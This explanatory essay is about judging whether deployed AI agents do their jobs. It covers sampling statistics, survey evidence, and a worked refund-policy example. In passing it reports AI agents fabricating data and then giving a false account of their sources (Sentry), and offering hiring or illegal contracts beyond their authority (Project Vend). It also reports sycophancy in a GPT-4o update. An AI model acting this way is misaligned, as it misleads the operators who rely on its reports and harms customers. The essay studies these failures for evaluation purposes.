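# Judging whether a deployed AI agent does its job well

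## What it means for an agent to run, and to do its job

An AI agent is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text) that uses tools over several steps to complete a task. A tool is any function the model can call, such as one that searches an order database, messages a customer or makes a payment. Companies use agents to answer customers, process insurance claims, diagnose faults in computer systems and write code. Evaluating a deployed agent means finding out how well it does its actual job. Testing the underlying model on exam questions or checking that the service is running isn't enough to show this.

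An imaginary online shop runs an agent that handles 2,000 refund requests a week. The agent can grant each request, refuse it or hand it over to a person. Each request is a case, and each attempt by the agent at a case is a run. Case and run need separate words because the same case can end differently on a second attempt. Language models pick their words partly at random, so an agent that refuses a request today might grant the identical request tomorrow. The trace is the full record of a run, including the messages, the tool calls, the tool results and the final state, such as whether the money has left the shop's account. Terms vary, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls a case a "task", a run a "trial" and a trace a "transcript".

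An agent makes many choices during a run, and most make no difference to the job. For example, it hardly matters whether the refund agent reads the order history before or after the customer's complaint. A decision is a point in the run where the agent's choice between actions does matter to the job. A run can contain several decisions, since whether the agent asks for a receipt may determine everything that follows. But the calculations in the refund example count only one decision per request, which is the final choice to refund, refuse or hand over.

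### Operational health and job performance

The invented shop's dashboard shows that the service is up, replies come quickly, technical errors are rare and requests close. But 200 of the agent's 2,000 decisions each week are wrong. In 120 of them it pays a refund to a customer who is not owed one, and in 80 it refuses a customer who is. The operator does not know this and could not learn it from the dashboard, because none of its figures depends on whether a refund was due.

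Operational health is whether the service is up, fast and free of technical errors. Job performance is how often and how badly the agent's decisions depart from what the job requires. The refund agent has excellent operational health but an error rate of 10%.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes much the same distinction in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4, March 2026). In this report, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) sorted the material from three workshops and 87 papers into six categories of monitoring. Operational monitoring measures the infrastructure to check whether the system maintains consistent service. Functionality monitoring measures the system's functions and capabilities to check whether it continues to work as intended. The other four categories are human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts.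 No single category covers job performance. Rao, Keller and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, and they place the quality of outputs partly under human factors, so anyone assessing job performance has to look at two categories or more.

Practitioners reported different difficulties in the two categories. Under operational monitoring, Rao and colleagues list logs scattered across distributed infrastructure and indirect costs that nobody tracks, which are engineering and accounting problems. Under functionality, they list missing baselines and thresholds, the difficulty of noticing gradual decline, and a lack of "ground truth", meaning trustworthy right answers to compare with what the system did. Detecting a wrong refund, unlike detecting a server outage, requires someone to have first decided what a right refund is. The phrase "continues to work as intended" also implies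 that the operator wrote the intention down and that the system met it at the start.

### A shop that stayed open and lost money

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, ran an experiment in which an agent kept running but did not do its job. They put the agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. Anthropic's June 2025 report, *Project Vend*, covers the first phase, which lasted about a month. The agent was a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that the staff called Claudius. It could search the web, write to suppliers, keep notes, talk to customers over the office chat system and change prices. Its explicit instructions were to generate profits and not let the balance fall below zero.

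The agent kept the shop running. It found suppliers for unusual products, reordered stock when it ran low, answered customers and turned down orders for harmful goods. But it lost money, and Anthropic describes how. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost and sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest drop in the shop's value. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, though they were about 99% of its customers. After an employee pointed this out, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

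None of the failures on the list is an outage or a failed tool call, so monitoring uptime and error rates would probably not have detected them. Anthropic attributes many of the mistakes to thin instructions and poor business tools, so the model may not be solely at fault. Job performance here means the performance of the whole system, including its tools and instructions.

The shop is a single, unusual case. Its customers were Anthropic staff, who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. Anthropic judged that the agent did worse than it would expect a human manager to do, but no human ran the same shop for a month for comparison.

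Phase two went better. Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), describes newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5), a customer database, an inventory system that showed what each item had cost, and an instruction to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared. Anthropic also added a second agent as "CEO", partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts then fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled over the same period. Refunds and credits give up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part of it. The CEO agent denied more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects the business started making money despite the CEO agent.

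Both agents still made unsound decisions in the profitable phase. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a later month, which a 1958 US law forbids, until a staff member stepped in. The shopkeeping agent also offered someone $10 an hour to work as a security officer, which is below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone. Someone had to read the conversations to find these problems, because they would not have shown up in any profit figure.

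The models in both phases date from 2025, so their specific mistakes are weak evidence about later models. The distinction between running and doing the job applies to any model.

### Which quality, which measure, what level

In one message, the CEO agent congratulated the shopkeeping agent on revenue of $408.75, or 208% of target. But the shopkeeping agent's job was to make a profit, and a shop can double its revenue by selling cubes below cost. The CEO agent treated high revenue as if it showed that the shopkeeping agent was doing its job well.

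Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on language models. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) reports that discussions of evaluation tend to mix up what to evaluate, how to measure it and what counts as acceptable, and calls these the construct, the measurement and the criterion. A construct is the quality that matters, such as helpfulness. A measurement makes it observable, and there are always several candidates: completion rates, satisfaction scores and expert ratings each capture only part of helpfulness. A criterion is the level that counts as good enough. In the paper's example, accuracy is the construct, the F1 score is the measurement and "F1 above 0.95" is the criterion. The F1 score is a single number that combines the share of the system's positive answers that were right with the share of actual positives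 it found.

For the invented refund agent, the quality that matters might be that its decisions follow the shop's refund policy. A measure could be the share of decisions in a random sample that an experienced member of staff finds wrong. The level is then a limit on that share, which the shop has to choose, and it may well want a stricter limit for wrongful refusals than for undue refunds. An operator can get any one of these three wrong while getting the other two right. An operator who counts closed requests may count them accurately but is measuring the wrong quality. One who carefully grades a thousand decisions without setting a limit can't use the result to judge whether the agent is good enough.

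Many teams have not yet made these choices explicitly. Twelve of the 19 people whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed start with "vibe checks", informal trials that end in a gut feeling. Several regard these as indispensable for discovering which qualities matter, which seems a fair reason to begin with them. The same paper cites an earlier study by Nahar and colleagues of Microsoft teams, many of which had "no effective methods for evaluating non-deterministic models beyond basic health checks".

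### How teams evaluate the agents they have deployed

The broadest evidence on current practice comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or in a final pilot and collected 306 online survey responses from people who build agents. The main results are based on the 86 responses that concerned systems in production or pilot use.

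When asked about their methods, 74% of respondents named some form of human checking, 52% named a model judge (a language model that grades the agent's work) or another model-based check, and 42% named fixed rules. Respondents could select multiple methods. Every interviewed team that used a model judge also used human review. The judge gave each answer a confidence score, and the team sent low-scoring answers to experts and spot-checked a random share of the rest.

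Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set, which Pan and colleagues define as a curated collection of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions of the system. The other five teams had built their own sets, one from scratch with expert labels and four from existing material such as logs and support tickets. In the survey, 39% had compared their agent with a way of doing the job without one, whether older software or people. Another 26% said that no meaningful alternative existed. The remaining third, roughly, had made no formal comparison although an alternative might have been available. They therefore lack a baseline, which is the measured performance of whoever or whatever did the job before.

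These percentages come from an optional second part of the survey, where the question about methods drew only 31 answers, so 74% is 23 people and 52% is 16. The question was which methods "give you confidence" in the quality of the outputs, "whatever 'high quality' means in your context". The answers therefore show what reassures developers, each using their own definition of quality, but not whether that reassurance is justified. The paper's abstract describes 74% as depending "primarily" on human evaluation, which can't be established from a question that let respondents tick every method that applied. Pan and colleagues warn that the sample probably leans towards their own professional networks, and they ask readers not to treat the figures as fixed estimates of prevalence. The data are also from 2025, and practice may have changed since.

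The paper's treatment of reliability, which it calls the top challenge in development, shows how easily the two senses of "working" merge. The abstract describes reliability as consistently correct behaviour over time, which is close to job performance. Later the paper adopts an engineering standard's definition, the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period, which could apply to a server that never crashes. The finding is based on a survey category that 38% of respondents ranked first. That category combines correct behaviour with scalability, response time and computing resources, so some of those respondents may have been worried about wrong decisions and others about slow ones.

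Despite these weaknesses, the study suggests that systematic measurement of decisions was not common in 2025. Much of the human checking happens while the agent is working. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and in several of the interviewed teams, an expert approved each action before it took effect. These checks give an operator some protection against bad decisions, but they don't produce an error rate unless someone counts the corrections. Nobody checks the invented refund agent's decisions in this way, except on the requests it hands over to a person.

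### How much a sample can tell

The refund agent's operator can find out about the 200 wrong decisions only by having someone check decisions one at a time. Checking all 2,000 every week would defeat the purpose of the agent, so the operator grades a random sample, and the number of errors in a sample varies by chance. If the true error rate is 10%, one random sample of 100 may contain 7 wrong decisions and the next 13, even though the agent has not changed.

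The standard error is the typical size of this scatter. If p is the share of wrong decisions in the sample and n is the number of decisions in it, then

standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

For 10 wrong decisions in 100, the standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed share, here from about 4% to about 16%. The 95% means that if the operator drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true rate.

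The table shows how the interval narrows as the operator grades more decisions, assuming each sample contains exactly 10% errors. The last column converts the interval into the number of wrong decisions in a week of 2,000 requests.

| Decisions graded | Wrong | Standard error (points) | 95% interval | Wrong decisions per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 4.2 | 1.7% to 18.3% | 34 to 366 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.0 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 82 to 318 |
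| 400 | 40 | 1.5 | 7.1% to 12.9% | 141 to 259 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.9 | 8.1% to 11.9% | 163 to 237 |

Halving the interval's width takes four times as many graded decisions, because n is under a square root. With fifty graded decisions, which may take a careful reviewer a full day, the operator can't tell a rather good agent from one that gets nearly a fifth of its cases wrong. The rate of one kind of error is even harder to estimate. Wrongful refusals make up 4% of the refund agent's decisions, and a sample of 100 that contains 4 of them gives an interval from almost zero to nearly 8%.

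The formula is an approximation, and it works poorly when the sample contains very few errors. With no errors, it gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the agent is perfect, so such cases need other methods. The interval also accounts only for random variation in sampling. If the reviewer misreads the refund policy or picks cases that look interesting, the true rate can lie well outside the interval.

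The survey of deployed agents illustrates both points. With 31 answers, the formula gives a range of 59% to 90% for the 74% who named human checking, and 34% to 69% for the 52% who named model-based checks. Pan and colleagues calculated their own intervals with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing answers and records how much the result varies. Neither method can correct for differences between the people who chose to answer and those who didn't.

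## Why watching a live agent is a weak way to judge it

An operator who never grades a random sample still forms a view of the agent by seeing how many cases it closes, hearing from customers, reading a few traces and comparing this month with last month. Each of these sources reveals some errors, but some kinds of error are more likely to show up than others. For example, a customer who is wrongly refused a refund has a reason to complain, while one who gets a refund they weren't owed does not. In a random sample, every decision has the same chance of being included.

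### Cases closed and work produced

The number of closed requests, like the other figures on the invented shop's dashboard, doesn't depend on whether the agent makes the right decisions. A worse agent might even close more requests, because skipping the order history would save it time. A closure count can reveal only failures that stop a request from closing, such as a crash or a timeout.

In *How I Evaluate AI Agents (and Why Most Teams Get It Wrong)*, a developer who runs two agents at a company called Voltade gives figures for the other kinds of failure. One agent, which answers customers on WhatsApp, completed 94% of its tasks without a technical error, but only 82% counted as fully successful once the developer included quality scores. Over three months, technical errors made up 23% of the agent's failures. In another 41%, it finished the task badly, for example by answering a question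 the customer had not asked. In the remaining 36%, it did nothing when it should have acted. These figures come from one developer, who doesn't report the number of cases and used a model judge for most of the grading, so the exact shares mean little for other agents.

Completion rates can also miss failures to act. If the agent doesn't recognise a message as a question, it may never open a task. The message is then missing from both the completed tasks and the total, so it doesn't affect the rate. The developer looks for such cases by comparing the number of messages received each day with the number answered, which requires a count of incoming messages that doesn't depend on the agent.

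Counting output has a similar problem, and the best evidence comes from software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of AI use with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They used a matched event study, which compares developers before and after they adopt a tool with similar developers over the same period. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits, or saved sets of code changes, by 40%. Interactive coding agents brought the cumulative increase to 140%, and autonomous agents to 180%.

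Finished products increased much less. MIT Sloan reports corresponding gains of 50% in projects and 30% in releases. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. They attribute the difference to bottlenecks in the work people still have to do before software can ship. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. At such a low value, extra AI work adds little unless human work grows with it.

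A company that judged a coding agent by its commits would have credited it with six times the gain that appeared in releases. Even the number of releases doesn't show whether the released software works. The study doesn't show that the additional code was bad, though, since new apps may need time to find users and people have limited time to use apps.

### The agent's account of its own work

Asking the agent whether it decided correctly adds little, because the model that made the decision also writes the explanation. Suppose the refund agent has misread the time limit for returns. It refuses a customer who is still within the limit and cites the wrong limit as its reason, so its explanation is consistent with its decision even though both are wrong. An agent that hands over cases it finds doubtful has the same weakness, because it won't hand over a case where it has misunderstood the rule.

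Sentry's *Reading the agent traces is how you make the call* (2026) describes an agent that made up data and then a source for it. A developer at Sentry, which sells software for monitoring errors and performance, had built the agent to help conference visitors plan their schedules. It used a cheap model for people who had not signed up. When the developer asked it to name some famous speakers, it replied that Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia, would be on the main stage. It also named a nonexistent founder of Stability AI.

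When the developer asked where Altman's name had come from, the agent said it came from the official conference data. It named the tool it had called and claimed that the tool returned the speakers for each session. The trace showed that the agent had called this tool, but the tool returned only the conference's tracks, each with an identifier, name, colour and description. The app sent each question down one of two paths, and the path for this question had no tool that could look up speakers.

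A quick look at the trace would have supported the agent's story, because the right tool was on the list of tools the agent had used. The developer had to open the tool call and read the result to find the fabrication. Any automatic check that tests only whether the agent consulted a source before answering would also have missed it. Sentry has a commercial interest in persuading people to read traces, and this was a cheap model in a small demonstration. Still, the example shows that an agent can give a detailed and false account of its own work, even when the operator asks directly.

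### Complaints and ratings

Customers are at least independent of the agent, but they report errors selectively. In the invented shop, the 120 customers who receive refunds they weren't owed have no reason to complain. The agent also wrongly refuses 80 customers. If one in four of them complains, the shop receives 20 complaints about 200 errors. A shop that counted only complaints would therefore estimate the error rate over 2,000 requests at 1%, when it is actually 10%.

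Complaints can even fall while errors rise. Suppose the shop adjusts its agent to approve refunds more readily. Wrongful refusals fall from 80 to 40 a week, and undue refunds rise from 120 to 300. Complaints drop from 20 to 10, but total errors rise from 200 to 340. A shop that kept adjusting the agent to reduce complaints would end up approving almost every refund.

If the shop knew that exactly one in four wrongly refused customers complained, it could multiply the 20 complaints by four and work out that the agent had wrongly refused 80 customers. It would need a separate study to learn that fraction, which may change with the size of the purchase or the effort of complaining. The shop can't estimate undue refunds this way, because they produce no complaints. Customers whom the agent rightly refused complain too, so the shop has to investigate each complaint before counting it as an error.

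Asking every customer for a rating doesn't remove the selection bias. A participant in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they're unhappy. According to research cited in their report, people may not report problems because it takes too much effort or because they don't know they can.

The people who do answer may also be rating something other than the decision. A developer of voice interfaces for cars told van der Maden and colleagues that, in user tests, the system sometimes did something only roughly related to the request. The engineers recognised a bug, but the user was delighted and believed the system had done exactly what they wanted. Similarly, a customer who gets a refund they weren't owed may well give the refund agent top marks.

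Seventeen of the 19 practitioners in that study collect user feedback, but several doubt the value of a thumbs up or thumbs down. One of them works on legal research, where an answer can go wrong in many specific ways, and a thumbs down doesn't show which one occurred. Some teams therefore add a menu of likely reasons for dissatisfaction. This helps them diagnose complaints, but it doesn't capture the views of customers who never respond.

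### Outcomes for the option not taken

Suppose that, besides relying on complaints, the shop inspects every item customers return for a refund. An inspection can show that an item was not faulty and the agent should not have refunded it. But when the agent refuses a refund, the customer keeps the item and nobody inspects it. Even perfect inspection would therefore find none of the 80 wrongful refusals.

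Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. It arises when a decision determines which cases get a label, meaning a known right answer. In the standard example, bail, the court finds out whether a defendant would fail to appear or commit another offence only if the judge releases them.

The problem distorts comparisons between agents as well as estimates for a single agent. A strict refund agent pays only the clearest claims, so the returned items are nearly always faulty and its inspection record looks excellent. An agent that refused every claim would have no undue refunds on its record. A more balanced agent also pays some doubtful claims, so its record looks worse.

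Waiting for more data won't help either. Rao and colleagues cite research that describes right answers after deployment as often late, costly or unavailable. Late answers eventually arrive, but even after two years of inspecting returned goods, the shop would have none from the customers it refused. It has to investigate some refusals on purpose, as it would in a random audit.

### Twenty clean traces

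A manager who reads traces can judge refusals as well as refunds, so spot checks are better evidence than any of the sources above, but they usually cover too few traces. Suppose the manager reads 20 of the invented agent's traces, drawn at random, and recognises every wrong decision. The agent gets 10% of its decisions wrong, so the chance that all 20 are right is 0.9^20, or about 12%. About one manager in eight would therefore find no fault with an agent that makes 200 wrong decisions a week. Wrongful refusals make up only 4% of decisions, so the chance of seeing none in 20 traces is 0.96^20, or about 44%.

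The standard error doesn't work for a clean sample, so the manager needs another method, which is to find the error rates at which such a sample would be a surprise. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n right decisions in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for p gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 20 traces contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. If the true rate were any higher than this limit, a sample of 20 would be free of errors less than 5% of the time.

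For larger samples, p is roughly 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. Taking logarithms turns the first equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is roughly 3.

| Clean traces read | 95% upper limit | 3/n | Wrong decisions still possible in a week of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 278 |
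| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 116 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 59 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 20 |

A manager who wants to support the claim that the agent errs in at most 1% of cases therefore has to read about 300 traces and find no errors. Twenty error-free traces can't even rule out the refund agent's actual error rate of 10%.

The calculation also assumes that the manager notices every error. A wrong refund can look reasonable until someone checks the order history against the policy. If the manager recognises only half of the wrong decisions, the chance of finding nothing in 20 traces rises from 12% to 0.95^20, or 36%, and the upper limit doubles to about 28%. The traces also need to be drawn at random, because short conversations, or the latest ones on a quiet morning, may not represent the rest.

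A spot check is more informative when it finds an error. One wrongful refusal among 20 traces proves that the agent sometimes refuses wrongly, and the trace may show why.

### Approval by a human reviewer

Where a person approves each action before it takes effect, the approval rate looks like a ready-made measure of quality. Suppose the invented shop has a clerk review all 2,000 decisions, and the clerk overturns 40 of them. The approval rate is 98%. If the clerk never overturns a right decision, then

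share overturned = error rate × share of errors the clerk catches

If the agent had an error rate of 2% and the clerk caught every error, the clerk would approve 98% of decisions. The approval rate would be the same with the agent's actual error rate of 10% and a clerk who catches one error in five, since 0.10 × 0.20 is also 0.02. In the second case, 160 wrong decisions a week go out with the clerk's approval. The shop can't tell from the approval rate which case it is in. It would have to find out how many errors the clerk catches, for instance by mixing in decisions it already knows are wrong.

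A low catch rate is quite plausible because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it independently. In a 1999 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, participants doing a simulated flight task with a mostly reliable computer aid missed events that the aid failed to flag, while people without the aid usually noticed them. Some also followed the aid's wrong prompts when other instruments contradicted them. The refund clerk is in a similar position, because the agent is usually right and presents each decision with a fluent justification and supporting evidence.

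The clerk is also under time pressure. At 30 seconds a decision, approvals take nearly 17 hours a week. Spending five minutes on each, which might be enough to read the order history and the policy, would take 167 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs. An operator that bought an agent to save labour is unlikely to pay for that.

Reviewers don't always give in so easily. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 software developers who accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Most reported making major changes to the code they did accept. But these were experts working on projects they had contributed to for five years on average, and other developers usually reviewed the result. Approval from such an expert means more than approval from a clerk with 30 seconds, and the approval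 rate alone doesn't show which kind of reviewer produced it.

### Before and after

An operator may also compare results from before and after deploying the agent. Suppose the invented shop starts using its agent in January and finds that complaints have halved since December. The agent might be responsible, but the Christmas returns have also ended. The shop needs to know how many complaints it would have had in January without the agent, and it can't learn that from December's complaints. It could find out by sending a random sample of January's requests through the old process as a comparison group.

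The Commonwealth Bank of Australia had to reverse a decision that relied on an assessment of this kind. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said call volumes were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and admitted that its initial assessment had not adequately accounted for all the relevant business considerations.

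The reversal shows that the bank misjudged how many people it needed, but not how well the bot answered callers. Calls can rise for reasons unrelated to a bot, and they might have risen further without it. Even a real fall in calls wouldn't show that the bot answered well, because some callers give up when they can't get past a bot.

People who use an AI system all day might seem better placed to judge its effect than a bank looking at call counts. The study by Becker and colleagues tested this belief. They work at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Their 16 developers proposed 246 real tasks from their own projects, such as fixing bugs, which took two hours on average. For each task, the developer first estimated how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI tools on it, which put 136 tasks in one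 group and 110 in the other. The effect is

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time. Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts were even further off. Economists predicted a reduction of 39% and machine learning researchers one of 38%.

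The raw averages differ by 34%. By chance, the tasks in the AI group were slightly harder, judging by the developers' advance estimates, and correcting for this brings the difference to 19%. That estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, but even the lower end is far from a 20% reduction in time.

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take long. Their predictions for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, where 1 would be a perfect match. But they misjudged the difference AI made. A developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and has to imagine the other version. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the output and sitting idle. Some said the work took less effort with AI, which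 could make it feel faster, though Becker and colleagues regard the evidence for this as unclear.

The slowdown itself applies to a narrow setting. The developers knew their code very well, the projects were large and had strict quality standards, and the tools dated from early 2025. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first study finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 new recruits finished an estimated 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower).

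METR considers these newer figures unreliable and thinks the true gains are probably larger, because the comparison depended on developers being willing to work without AI. Many no longer wanted to do half of their work that way, so some of the keenest AI users stayed out of the study. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made these problems worse.

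Self-reports remained easy to collect even as the experiment became harder to run. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three differently worded questions about the value of their work, respondents reported median gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can increase more than value because people take on tasks that AI makes quick but that matter little, such as building an elaborate dashboard.

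Respondents put their gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times. The first experiment measured a slowdown during a period that included that month, although it studied different people and measured time instead of value. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier results, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of at least ten times on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The survey can't establish how much AI helps, because the sample is far from random and only about 2% of those contacted by email responded. But it gives an operator good reason to check a user's estimate of an agent's benefit against a measurement before accepting it.

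### What informal checking is good for

Watching a live agent is still useful, because a measurement can detect only the errors that someone thought to measure, and informal checking is often how people discover the others. Sentry's developer says that a simple automatic test, comparing every name in an answer with the conference database, would probably have caught the made-up speakers. But nobody expects that particular failure on the first day, and the developer wrote the test only after reading the trace. A team can find some of these failures before release by deliberately asking questions that its data can't answer, which would have exposed this one.

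Van der Maden and colleagues defend informal checks as "necessary adaptations" to language models, because the same prompt can produce different answers, users legitimately disagree about what is good, and general metrics often miss what matters in a particular product. Earlier studies had treated the reliance on manual testing as a burden or as a phase that would pass once better metrics arrived.

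Some of the practices they describe are more systematic than the name "vibe check" suggests. A designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, checked whether each result sounded like the character, and scored it out of ten in a large spreadsheet. A researcher at an educational company kept a list of the qualities behind his likes and dislikes and turned them into explicit criteria. A data scientist first tried a model by hand to learn what to look for, then generated many more answers under different settings for users to rate.

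The interviews are only weak evidence that these checks are necessary, because the study records what practitioners say they do and doesn't test how many faults their checks catch. Even if a designer has a good instinct for faults, their marks can show which prompt sounds best to them but not how often the finished assistant will get a character wrong.

OpenAI has described a case in which informal impressions picked up a problem that its metrics missed. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, its account from May 2025, says that its standard evaluations had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but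 that some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically measured sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive results, which it later called the wrong decision.

User ratings may have been part of the cause. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI says that such feedback can favour more agreeable answers. The testers' unease was better evidence than OpenAI took it to be. But a single case can't show how reliable such unease is in general, because that would also require counting the updates that felt wrong to testers and turned out to be harmless. When testers have doubts like this, it is sensible to investigate before release by building a test for the suspected fault.

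An evaluation can reveal a fault without showing how to fix it, even when it produces formal scores. Van der Maden and colleagues found that 17 of the 19 practitioners in their study struggled to turn evaluation results into improvements, a problem they call the results-actionability gap. One cause is vague feedback. When a tester said that one team's chatbot seemed patronising, the team took the remark seriously but could not tell from it whether to change the tone, the length of the answers or the persona. The other cause is that many parts of the system interact, so a poor score may come from the model, the prompt's wording, the search that supplies documents or a combination. The researchers advise changing one thing at a time and recording the effect.

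Traces can show where a run went wrong. In Sentry's case, the developer used the trace to find the path that could not look up speakers, then corrected the routing and told the model never to name a speaker whom no tool had returned. The developer also kept the cheap model, judging it good enough for anonymous visitors to a conference site. That choice depended on how much a wrong answer would matter, which neither the trace nor a test score could show.

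One of the practitioners tried to get such a judgement from colleagues in advance by asking what they would do if a product scored 0.5 on the team's measure of how well its answers matched its source documents. The best answer was that they would watch for trends. Nobody answered when the practitioner asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores.

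## Writing down what a right decision is

Nobody can grade a sample of decisions without first deciding what counts as a wrong one. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) adapt methods that engineers use for machines to AI systems. They argue that a claim of reliability is valid only with a definition of failure, evidence, and an operating range, meaning the conditions in which the system should work.

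Their analysis of self-driving cars shows how much depends on these choices. Companies testing these cars in California report disengagements, or exits from autonomous mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo had more disengagements than Zoox (224 versus 58) but far fewer per 1,000 miles (0.083 versus 0.593), because its cars drove much further. Neither measure counts crashes or dangerous driving in which the human never took over, so another definition of failure could rank the same cars differently.

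The paper proposes a way of working and doesn't test whether operators who follow it end up with better agents.

### From a policy to decision points

Suppose the invented shop has this refund policy:

- Customers can return unused items within 30 days of delivery for a full refund.
- The shop refunds faulty items for a year after delivery. If the item cost more than $50, the customer must send a photo of the fault.
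- The shop refunds personalised items only if they are faulty.
- Refunds go to the original payment method.
- A member of staff decides requests for more than $200 and any request that looks fraudulent.

This isn't yet enough for a grader, because it leaves open what the agent should do when two orders fit the complaint or the photo is blurred. The shop therefore follows some requests from start to finish and lists the points where the agent makes a choice that matters. For each point, it writes down the information available, the acceptable options, the forbidden ones and the conditions for handing over.

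| Decision point | Information available | Acceptable | Forbidden | Hand over when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which order is this about? | Message, customer's account, order database | Pick the only order that fits, or ask the customer | Opening another customer's order | No order fits after one question |
| Is there enough evidence? | Reason given, price, any photo | Ask for a photo if the item cost over $50 and the customer reports a fault | Deciding such a claim without a photo | A second photo is still unclear |
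| May the agent decide? | Amount, past requests | Continue if the amount is $200 or less and nothing suggests fraud | Deciding a larger or suspicious request | The amount is over $200 or the request looks fraudulent |
| Refund or refuse? | Delivery date, type of item, evidence | Refund if the policy allows it, otherwise refuse and explain | Making up an exception or a rule | The policy doesn't cover the case |
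| How should the money go out? | Price paid, payment method, earlier refunds | Pay the price once, to the original method | Paying another account or paying twice | The original card no longer works |

The 200 errors a week still include only errors in the final choice. The other decision points help explain how the agent reached that choice. The information available includes anything the agent could have looked up with its tools. If it refuses a refund without checking a delivery date that was in the database, the missing information doesn't excuse the decision.

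The reference decision is the decision, or set of acceptable decisions, that a grader compares with the agent's. Sometimes the reference decision is to hand the case over to a person. Pan, Hong and Xie count a hand-over as reliable behaviour when the system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete. But the shop has to count needless hand-overs as errors, because otherwise an agent that handed over all 2,000 requests would have a perfect record without saving any work.

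Pan, Hong and Xie recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted account on the company's systems. The agent can still break a written rule, so the shop's payment tool should reject any refund over $200 without staff approval.

Rules can also conflict. Suppose the shop tells the agent to keep regular customers happy, and one of them wants to return an unused lamp on day 32. The time limit favors a refusal, but the other instruction favors a refund. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines this problem in rubrics, or written lists of grading criteria. If a rubric doesn't specify how to resolve conflicts, a model judge can still agree with a human grader, but the rubric doesn't justify the verdict of either. In the paper's tests, judges without a reasoning step chose whichever answer met more of the criteria,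 though the rubric contained no such rule. The paper proposes making graders declare any trade-off they use. The shop can then add that trade-off to the policy if it accepts it.

### The operating range and the four levels of failure

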